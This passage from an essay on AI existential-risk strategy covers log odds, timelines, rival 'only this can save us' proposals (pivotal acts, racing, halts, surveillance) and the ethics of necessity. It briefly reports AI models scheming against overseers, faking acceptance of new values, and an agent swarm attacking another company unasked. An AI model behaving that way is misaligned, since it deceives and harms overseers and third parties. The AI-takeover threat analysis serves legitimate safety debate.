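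Raemon's post has some evidence that people misjudge such chances. He asked three junior alignment researchers to plan a complete solution to a level of Baba Is You before making a move. Each decided the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and put the chance of that at about 70%. Each was wrong, then made two more assumptions that were also wrong. If those estimates had been accurate and independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000.

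It was a small, informal exercise, and puzzle designers try to mislead people. A later group, with more experienced and more pessimistic members, did better. But the researchers had an advantage that people facing real problems may lack, because the puzzle's designer had guaranteed that a solution existed. This gave them some reason to believe whatever a solution seemed to require. They went wrong because there was another solution they hadn't seen. Someone who says "this must be true or we're doomed" can make the same mistake, and has no guarantee that a solution exists.

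Finally, Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes take money and people away from sounder work, and that their inventors tend to brush off criticism by saying we're doomed otherwise. Anyone can say that about any scheme, however bad, so it can't show that a scheme is worth trying.

Yudkowsky argued about this with a commenter who favoured unethical long shots. He asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing even though everybody would almost certainly die anyway, even if it worked. The commenter agreed that the odds were low, then proposed giving two researchers free access to methamphetamine and LSD and letting one control an electrode in the other's pleasure centres. Yudkowsky advised him to "exhale, step back" and not to damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real chance. He added that people who throw away their ethics tend to imagine they must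 be getting something in return.

The commenter then asked about enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that there was time, but favoured starting anyway. So he could support a plan that was unlikely to work, but he objected to doing something definitely wrong for a scheme that nobody had shown would help.

### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds always adds one unit, which he calls a bit. How much that adds to the chance of survival depends on where you start:

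| Odds of survival | After doubling | Chance before | Chance after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 2 to 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 90.9% | 95.2% | 4.3 |

The chance of survival plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. In the drone dialogue, Coral estimates that tactful advice might multiply the project's odds of success by five, from 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000, both of which round to 0.0%.

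He prefers log odds because he thinks small improvements can multiply. If our odds of survival are 1 to 1,000 and ten projects each double them, they end up at 1,024 to 1,000, or about a 51% chance. The first project adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds almost seventeen, but the final odds would be the same in any order. Someone who judged the early projects by percentage points alone might never have started them.

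But another commenter showed that log odds make a poor final goal. A gamble that leaves us with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, equally likely, gives a 0.55% chance overall, so it is better than a guaranteed 0.5% chance. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log odds would turn it down. They might even refuse to learn facts that could change their estimate.

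Yudkowsky replied that in the long run you should aim to raise the actual probability, and that log odds are a short-term guide while the chances are low. He compared this to gambling with a limited bankroll. If you expect many more bets, you shouldn't take one that doubles your money 51% of the time and bankrupts you the other 49%.

The distinction matters when a step does harm. At odds of 1 to 10,000, an extra bit of dignity saves only one world in ten thousand, even though it sounds like solid progress. People in all ten thousand would suffer whatever harm the step did, so percentage points are the right measure for weighing that harm.

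### Outs that nobody knows

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with most of Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the slogan. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that "dying with dignity" normally refers to terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. He wanted people to think instead of a good Magic player who knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win. A leading alignment researcher had told him that constantly hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. If so, pessimism may make failure more likely, as doubt does for James's climber.

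Ladish meant that people should work on something that has to go right to avoid extinction, which he distinguishes from betting on a convenient improbability. Suppose survival requires three independent things to go right, each with a 10% chance, so our overall chance is 0.1%. A researcher who raises one of the three to 20% doubles our overall chance, even if she expects the other two to fail.

She multiplies the same small probabilities as the person who piles up assumptions, but she doesn't treat any of those assumptions as fact. Her work would also help anyone who found another way to get the other two things. Yudkowsky similarly wanted a place that could run unpublished projects and be ready for any lucky break.

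Several readers thought the card game was a bad model for the world. A Magic player has built her own deck and can often list the cards that would save her. One commenter wrote that in life you never know all your outs, and that people who play to the ones they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. Suppose we have a 1% chance of success through an out we know about and a 3% chance through outs we don't. A drastic plan that doubles the known chance and halves the unknown one lowers our total chance from 4% to 3.5%, but the planners would see only the rise from 1% to 2%.

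Another commenter noted that one of our outs may be that things aren't as bad as they look. If so, sensible play will usually beat a desperate gamble. Wizards of the Coast advise a losing player who can't see clear outs to complicate the game, because unexpected things happen in a messy position. A card player who would have lost anyway is no worse off for trying this, but making the world messier hurts people immediately and could close off outs as easily as open them.

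A card player also makes decisions alone. Raemon imagined a hundred people who all play to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to undermine each other. One group might try to win the trust of AI companies to influence them from inside, while another tries to turn the public against the same companies. Either approach might help if everyone took it, but pursuing both could achieve less than pursuing just one.

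Ladish accepted that the slogan might encourage dangerous plans, but said that it doesn't justify carrying out bad ones. He was somewhat reassured that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at executing them. His critic was less reassured, because doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh the good ones.

Another commenter pointed out that even someone who knows every out has to ask whether the best one is worth the sacrifice. Unlike a losing hockey team, we still have a lot to lose. A painful step might be worthwhile if it improves our chances by 2% but not if it improves them by 0.02%, even if no other step would improve them more.

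### Short and long timelines

In 2025 and 2026, people working on AI safety often used similar reasoning to decide which future to plan for. Many argued for acting as if "timelines" were short, meaning that AI would soon become powerful enough to transform the world. If that happens, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have more influence.

People can also use the idea of playing to outs to argue for long timelines. Someone who thinks we are almost certain to die if AI comes soon may decide that only the slower worlds can be saved. The logistic curve shows how both groups could be right by their own lights. Suppose that some piece of work doubles the odds of survival in any world:

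| Estimated chance of survival | Gain if AI comes soon | Gain if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| 1% if soon, 50% if late | 1 point | 17 points |
| 50% if soon, 99% if late | 17 points | 0.5 points |

So a pessimist should plan for late arrival and an optimist for early arrival, if the two are equally likely and the work is equally effective in both. Neither of those conditions is safe to assume. We also need to know how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Altogether:

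value of planning for a scenario = its probability × the reduction in risk we could achieve there × the value of the future if we avoid disaster

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill estimated the last of these for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They set aside how likely each date was. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, they valued a future without an AI takeover as follows:

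| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill rated the 2027 scenario lower mainly because a very fast transition might let a handful of people seize power, and the 2045 scenario lower mainly because authoritarian countries would probably have more control over AI by then. On Taylor's figures, people should favour the 2027 scenario over the 2035 one only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more in 2027. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%.

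The two authors would therefore give opposite advice to a researcher who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario and by 1.5 points in the 2027 one. Even on Taylor's figures, the researcher's work would be worth only about 17% more in the 2027 scenario, so she should still plan for 2035 if she thought that scenario was 20% more likely than the 2027 one.

Taylor and MacAskill thought that experienced people who could start work immediately probably had enough extra influence to focus on short timelines, but that funders probably didn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. For work on making the future better, rather than on preventing takeover, they tentatively favoured long timelines. They admitted that their ranking might have been different if they had made the estimates on another day. The comparison therefore gives some people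 a modest reason to lean towards one scenario, but it doesn't justify treating the others as impossible.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warned against planning as if one credible outcome were certain. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible. Planning on the most likely outcome can be nearly as bad. In a forecast by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Ord cites, AI was most likely to match top human experts during the next US presidential term, but the chance of that was only 35%.

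Ord recommended hedging, or putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because we are least prepared for it. He thought governments did too little of this, while people already working on AI safety might have gone past hedging and started betting on it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still wanted a balanced portfolio. The introduction to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists a common mistake, which is choosing the plan that minimises regret rather than the one that does the most good. An author would make this mistake if she refused to start a five-year book only because she would regret starting it if AI came first.

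Some people who prefer to plan for short timelines reply that they can do the long-term work later if AI progress turns out to be slow. That is true of some work, but not of training a generation of researchers or founding a new field, which take years no matter how much money anyone spends.

A commenter on Ord's essay argued that work aimed at short timelines usually does little harm if timelines turn out to be long. Another disagreed, citing AI companies that race to lead the field because they think powerful AI is coming soon and want to be the ones to make it safe. If they are wrong about the timing, they may have helped bring powerful AI about sooner.

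## Rival claims about the one step that could prevent an AI catastrophe

Some AI companies race to lead the field so that they can make AI safe. Their many critics disagree about what should happen instead. Some want whoever first builds a powerful and obedient AI to use it to stop everyone else. Others want governments to halt AI development everywhere, and a few think an advanced society can last only if it watches all its members. Each proposal rests on claims about what survival requires, and each has serious defenders.

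### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single large action meant to end the danger that anyone will build a catastrophic AI. In the version of *AGI Ruin* that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that humanity needs one. The chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so more and more groups will be able to build a dangerous system. He guesses that within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. A developer who builds only weak, harmless systems does nothing to stop them, so Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to use a powerful AI to stop the rest while very few groups have one.

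His usual example is destroying the chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He doesn't expect anyone to find a gentle version, because if a weak and safe system could stop every other project, people could probably do it now without waiting for AI.

The harm he accepts is large. An AI strong enough for the job could also kill everyone if its makers had aligned it badly. Even if it worked, its owners would override governments and destroy other people's property without asking anyone.

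Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had heard a version of this argument from dozens of people by 2022. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were not. He set it out like this:

1. Powerful AI could cause human extinction if its makers don't align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe one lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AI to shut the others down by force.

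Critch accepts the first two claims, except that he would say "if the world lets other projects continue". With that change, the premises show only that somebody has to stop dangerous projects, not that the company with the AI has to do it, or do it alone. Long before it has such an AI, the company will probably have developed other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

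He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Rivals will learn from former staff that the company means to attack them, and will race harder. The company will have to hire people who are willing to attack outsiders, and those people may not trust each other. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

How much this fear matters depends on how likely survival already is. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of carrying out a planned pivotal act, and the act would make survival certain. If the act never happens, the fear caused by the plan lowers everyone's chance of survival from 70% to 60%. The plan then reduces the overall chance from 70% to 64%. But if the chance was only 5% to begin with and fear lowers it to 3%, the plan raises the overall chance from 5% to 12.7%. Two people who agree with everything Critch says about fear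 could therefore still disagree about the plan because they start with different estimates of the chance of survival.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, accepts that humanity may need a drastic change of course, but he wants many states and companies to each carry out part of it. His example is an "immune system" for AI, in which different institutions would make the internet far more secure and, country by country, install equipment that could shut down computers running rogue AI. He admits that this would take a lot of coordination, but thinks it would frighten people less than one laboratory trying to change the whole world.

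Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone could be sure that the people in charge would stay friendly. He said that he had chosen a frightening example on purpose, and that Critch's proposal sounded less scary only because it was vague. This is fair, since Critch had set aside the question of whether his system would work. But Yudkowsky is vague too. He says every pivotal act he knows of is politically unmentionable, and he doesn't name the one he would choose, so nobody can compare the two plans properly.

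Events in 2026 gave some support to Critch's idea that evidence can bring in outsiders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had told an interviewer in 2024 that "we don't have an emergency". In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave this attack as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These modest steps are nowhere near enough to stop every dangerous project.

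### Building it first

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, and Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how people build it. A careful company can develop safety methods and publish them for others to use. It can also get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, for example, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

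In this form, the argument is better than the three-line survival argument. Amodei says that the risk is lower with Anthropic than it would be without it, which is the comparison that matters. He doesn't say that every surviving world contains the company. He also denies that he is rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He comes closer to a survival argument when he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

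Amodei accepts that his strategy speeds up AI development. A company has more influence when it leads, but leading also pushes everyone else to go faster, which he calls a real tension. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the careful company. If its example improves everyone's methods enough to cut the risk by a quarter, the risk falls to 15%. If the extra competition then raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20%, and the company has made no net difference. Amodei thinks his company's record supports the strategy, but his hiring stories are evidence only about its influence, not about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive.

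Amodei's critics doubt that Anthropic has stayed careful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. If the accusations are right, they damage Amodei's argument as well as the company's reputation, since rivals can copy weaker pledges as easily as stronger ones. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

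More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants a worldwide halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster. The signatories agree about what is wrong with Anthropic but would replace its strategy with ones opposed to each other.

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. He said the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

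By November, Amodei was proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Laws that bind every company would make safety depend less on which one is ahead. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model.

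Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It helps that he names something that would change his mind, but the people judging whether it has happened would profit from carrying on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A developer's caution won't reassure someone who thinks nobody can currently solve alignment.

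### An enforced worldwide halt

In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, countries would track the chips and limit the computing power that anyone could use, then lower the limit as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

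He and Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, even if a democracy or a careful company won the race to build it. Researchers at MIRI later published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap AI training and check how countries were using their chips.

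This is compatible with *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky wrote that we can't just decide not to build powerful AI but made an exception for a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. His view of the danger stayed almost the same, but he seems to have become slightly more hopeful about what the public might accept, so he recommended a different step. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on hearing of the danger, often said that perhaps nobody should build such AI, and this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

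The obvious objection is war. Some readers of the *Time* article said that the plan made sense for someone who was 99% sure of doom but was insane for anyone who put the risk below 20%. That isn't quite right, because we also need to know how much the halt would reduce the risk. Suppose that enforcing it adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity:

| Risk from AI without a halt | Risk from AI with a halt | Average share of humanity surviving without a halt | Average share surviving with a halt |
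|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 19% | 80% | 79.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 1.95% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% can therefore support the halt only if it works well. At 99%, even a partly effective halt is better by this measure, since almost everyone the war killed would have died later anyway. But the war's victims would still lose the years in between, which also matter.

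Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without setting off a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Defenders of the halt also point out that most countries would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions first, particularly if all the great powers had signed. That makes the 5% in the table less likely, but it assumes that the great powers have already signed, which is the hardest part of the politics.

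Amodei objects that a halt is neither possible nor desirable. Even a slowdown made little sense to him in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the simple ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky thinks making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, and much of their disagreement about policy comes from their different views of how much time is needed.

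People also worry about the power a halt would give its enforcers. At first, inspectors could watch a few thousand large data centres. But if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on less hardware, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a ban might cover only AI more capable than today's, though the boundary would be fuzzy, or it might cover all machine learning or even programming languages. They consider a period of a few thousand years, and to protect people for that long, a ban would also have to outlast every government that exists today.

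### Watching everyone

Bostrom made the most general argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which isn't mainly about AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories. He thinks civilisation might not have lasted long if anyone could have made them at home.

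He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually draw a black ball, and that it will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world is governed quite differently by then. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no world authority can reliably stop states from doing so. People also have every kind of motive, and a few would like to destroy everything.

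Persuading those few to change their minds wouldn't be enough. If a million people had the means to cause a disaster, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 63%. Halving each person's chance would still leave a 39% chance of disaster. Bostrom also doubts that we could stop people from inventing dangerous things, so he concludes that stability would require very effective policing and much stronger global governance. In an extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when it picks up something suspicious.

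Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for such policing, to be weighed against the danger that a tyrant would use it.

His definition of devastation includes any event as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. People could recover from either, so even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that every surviving world contains mass surveillance.

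The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government might be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent, because it could become totalitarian. Totalitarian governments have had to compete with freer countries, and their people could see that life was better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and its people would have nowhere to escape to, so it might last for a very long time.

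Surveillance would also have to be almost perfect. If a hundred people a year tried to cause a disaster and the authorities caught 99% of them, one a year would get through on average. If the system flagged just one innocent person in 100,000 each year, that would be about 80,000 people worldwide.

Some critics would rather make the attacks fail. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better protection against infections and more secure software. Nobody knows whether defences can keep up with every future weapon, but as long as that remains possible, the claim that only surveillance can prevent a catastrophe is too strong.

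### How many ways there are to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four routes are a useful check on all these claims. They treat the routes as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They work this out for several imaginary people, whose views they use to show how far the answers can differ:

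| | Scientific barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Each percentage is the chance that a route works if the ones to its left have failed. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%.

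On the same figures, the person who is hopeful about a ban sees a 5% chance that a scientific barrier saves us and a 28.5% chance that a ban does (30% of the remaining 95%). Alignment adds 13.3% and oversight 5.3%, which brings the total chance of survival to about 52%. Even this person therefore expects a ban to be what saves us in only about 55% of surviving worlds. To claim that every surviving world contains a ban, they would have to lower all their other estimates to zero.

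The list of routes may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) that we might survive even if nobody has aligned or is overseeing powerful AI systems, because there are many of them and the others would stop any that tried to take over. Adding "or something else" to the list would make it complete, but nobody can estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Dung concludes that listing ways to survive tends to make the danger look too high, while listing ways to die tends to make it look too low, so we should do both.

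In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth route and say that their list isn't the uniquely correct one. They don't expect it to change the estimate much. They argue that if you list all the usual reasons why a friend might miss your party, it would be odd for the real reason to be something else. But we know those reasons from long experience, and we have no experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence. Even one overlooked route, like the hiker's ford, would defeat an "only X" claim.

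In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc thinks Cappelen and colleagues are too pessimistic about one of the original four. Countries have conflicting goals and want power, but they don't usually exterminate each other. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he should seek as much as possible. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries hold back partly because they can hurt each other, whereas we might be unable to hurt a superintelligence. They also cite experiments in which AI models schemed against their overseers or pretended to have accepted new values.

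Other critics argue that survival is harder. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should put the risk higher than it first seems, because of how the layers are related. Suppose, for example, that each layer's chance of failing could be anything from 0 to 100%, with no reason to favour any figure. On average, all four layers would fail 6.25% of the time if their chances were unrelated, but 20% of the time if some hidden factor gave them all the same chance.

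The routes can also conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. Someone relying on oversight should want to prevent as many accidents as possible, while someone hoping for a ban might see accidents as the best chance of getting one. Cappelen and colleagues recommend only making good use of accidents that happen anyway, not causing them.

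Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that this would always work. Some dangers build up without any accident to warn people. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. As long as they could borrow from each other, nothing went wrong that might have led to stricter rules. If society comes to depend on AI in a similar way, the first serious accident could itself be the catastrophe. A regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would also be using the accident's victims merely as a means to help others.

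### When the claims conflict

Suppose one person says that every surviving world contains a worldwide halt, and another says that every surviving world contains a careful company that builds superintelligence first. No world can contain both, so if survival is possible, at least one of these people is wrong.

Some pairs conflict less directly. A strict halt might need a lot of surveillance, and a company that built superintelligence first could use it for a pivotal act. But anyone who says that their step alone can save us is ruling out the others, so at most one of the four claims can be true, and all four could easily be false.

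The form of the argument can't tell us which, because all four share it. Each depends on a different claim about why the alternatives would fail:

| "Only this can save us" | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| A pivotal act | Governments won't stop dangerous projects in time, even when they see good evidence |
| A careful company in the lead | Nobody can enforce a halt, and the other builders would be fatally careless |
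| A worldwide halt | Nobody can learn to align or control superintelligence soon enough |
| Mass surveillance | Defences can't keep up, and we can't keep dangerous tools out of most people's hands |

People can collect evidence on these questions about politics, engineering and weapons, but until they have much more of it, nobody should be very sure of an "only X" claim. If four equally large groups were each 90% sure of a different "only X" claim, at least three would be wrong, so people who felt 90% sure would be right at most a quarter of the time.

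## Harming others to avert a catastrophe

Someone who could prove that only one action can save us would still have to justify the harm it would do to other people. In 1884, English judges ruled that a killing was murder even though the jury had found that it offered the only real chance of survival.

### The men in the boat

On 5 July 1884, a storm forced the crew of an English yacht into an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The crew were Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a seaman called Brooks, and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. They had two tins of turnips and later caught a turtle. By the twentieth day they had eaten nothing for eight days, and Parker, who had drunk seawater, lay helpless in the bottom of the boat. Dudley had suggested drawing lots to decide who should die for the others, but Brooks refused and nobody asked Parker. Dudley then killed the boy, with Stephens's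 agreement but not Brooks's. All three men fed on the body until a ship rescued them four days later.

In *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that there had been "no appreciable chance of saving life except by killing some one", and that the men would probably have starved before the ship came. The defence argued that this necessity made the killing lawful. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, rejected the argument on behalf of all five judges.

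He pointed out that the killing would have been unnecessary if a ship had come the next day, and useless if no ship had ever come. It could save the men only if a ship arrived after they would otherwise have starved but before the food it provided ran out. That is what happened, but Dudley couldn't have known it would. The killing was certain to take away whatever chance Parker had of surviving.

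Most of Coleridge's reasons would apply even if Dudley had known exactly when the ship was coming. The law allowed people to kill an attacker in self-defence, but Parker hadn't threatened anyone. Coleridge quoted an earlier judge, Matthew Hale, who thought that a man threatened with death should die rather than kill an innocent person. Hale had also denied that a starving man may steal food. Coleridge didn't accept that people must always preserve their own lives, since a captain may have a duty to die for his passengers.

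Coleridge also asked who should judge whether a killing was necessary. He said the defence's principle "leaves to him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity". Dudley and Stephens had chosen Parker, the weakest person in the boat, although the jury saw no more need to kill him than to kill one of the men. So even if they could survive only by killing somebody, the victim did not have to be Parker.

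The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. Coleridge admitted that judges sometimes have to set standards they couldn't meet themselves. Courts can show mercy to desperate people without approving of what they did, but someone who makes a survival argument wants approval before acting.

English judges have since accepted necessity as a justification for killing in at least one case. In 2000, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one. Without it, both would probably have died within months. The weaker girl depended on her sister's heart and lungs and could not have lived alone, so nobody had to choose which twin to save.

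### What an emergency has to show

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about the details, but someone who wants to justify serious harm as a defence against a threat usually has to answer four questions:

- Is the threat real and imminent?
- Is there a less harmful way to stop it?
- Is the harm proportionate to the good it would do?
- Does the act have a reasonable prospect of success?

The claim that every surviving world contains X bears only on whether there is a less harmful way to avert the catastrophe. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is close, or that survival is worth what X would do to people. Even if every surviving world contains X, X could fail to prevent the catastrophe 9,999 times in 10,000.

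Even if a harmful action is the most likely to work, that doesn't by itself rule out less harmful alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who has a 90% chance of surviving if he kills his attacker and a 10% chance if he only breaks the attacker's arm. Most people would accept his killing the attacker. If breaking the arm would work 70% of the time, killing may be wrong, even though it is still more likely to save him. People therefore have to weigh the harm of each option against its chance of success.

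Some philosophers would widen the comparison further to include other threats that the same effort could reduce. Suppose one runaway trolley will kill five people unless you turn it onto a track where it will kill a workman. A second trolley will kill five other people unless you turn it onto an empty track, and you have time to turn only one. You should turn the second, because that saves five people without killing anyone. Similarly, a government shouldn't kill people to reduce one extinction risk if it could use the same effort to reduce another by as much without killing anyone.

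People can also create their own emergencies. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man destroys his stun gun and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him dead. His earlier choice makes it harder for him to claim that he had to kill. A company that helped start an arms race is in a similar position when it claims that the race leaves it no choice.

Whether a harm is proportionate depends on who suffers it. Philosophers call a person "liable" to harm if they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because they are wrongly threatening someone. If a gang is trying to murder one innocent person, the victim may kill several gang members to survive. But if the victim's grenade would also kill a passer-by, saving one life isn't enough to justify throwing it, because the passer-by isn't liable and the good therefore has to be much greater than the harm. Most of the people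 who would suffer from a drastic step to prevent extinction aren't liable either.

### Supreme emergency

Coleridge set aside killing in war, where the argument from necessity has had more success. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) argued that a country may attack innocent civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and extraordinary, such as the enslavement or massacre of a whole people, and there must be no other reasonable way to avert it.

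His example is the British bombing of German cities. In late 1940, after the fall of France, Britain had hardly any other way to attack Germany. Its bombers could operate effectively only at night and could not aim well. A 1941 study found that, of the planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the target. Bomber Command therefore aimed at the cities themselves. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

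Walzer thought Nazi rule would have been so terrible, and seemed so close, that British leaders could justify the early raids. He called the decision a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. In his view, the civilians kept their rights, and the leaders who overrode them had to accept that they were acting as criminals. He would not put numbers on the chances, but he thought the case for bombing grew stronger as a German victory looked more likely.

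Walzer also thought the emergency had ended by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany too. British bombers killed most of their civilian victims after that. Defenders of the later raids said the bombing shortened the war and saved lives overall. Walzer replied that this wouldn't justify the raids even if it were true.

An exception like this is easy to abuse, as Walzer's own history shows. Churchill called Britain's position a supreme emergency in 1939, before the Allied armies had fought a battle. He wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore. Britain did so in April 1940, and Germany, which had known about the plans for months, invaded Norway the next day. Germany conquered the country and kept its ore supply. Walzer concludes that there had been no emergency yet. Churchill still had full confidence in the navy,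 and Walzer thinks he exaggerated the danger to get around the usual rules of war.

In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could use the same excuse. Both sides in a war may believe that defeat would destroy them. Nathan Colaner points out that the exception seems to make just war theory contradict itself, since the theory would say both that soldiers may never target civilians and that they sometimes may. In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) defends Walzer by arguing that his exception is narrow and fits his wider views about morality and political community.

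It is harder to explain why communities should have this exception. Walzer agrees that one person may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself, and admits that he isn't sure why a nation may. If the reason were the number of lives at stake, large nations would have more rights than small ones, which he doubts. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz contrasts Walzer's position with the view that civilians' immunity is absolute. The absolute view avoids this problem but forbids attacking civilians even to prevent a genocide.

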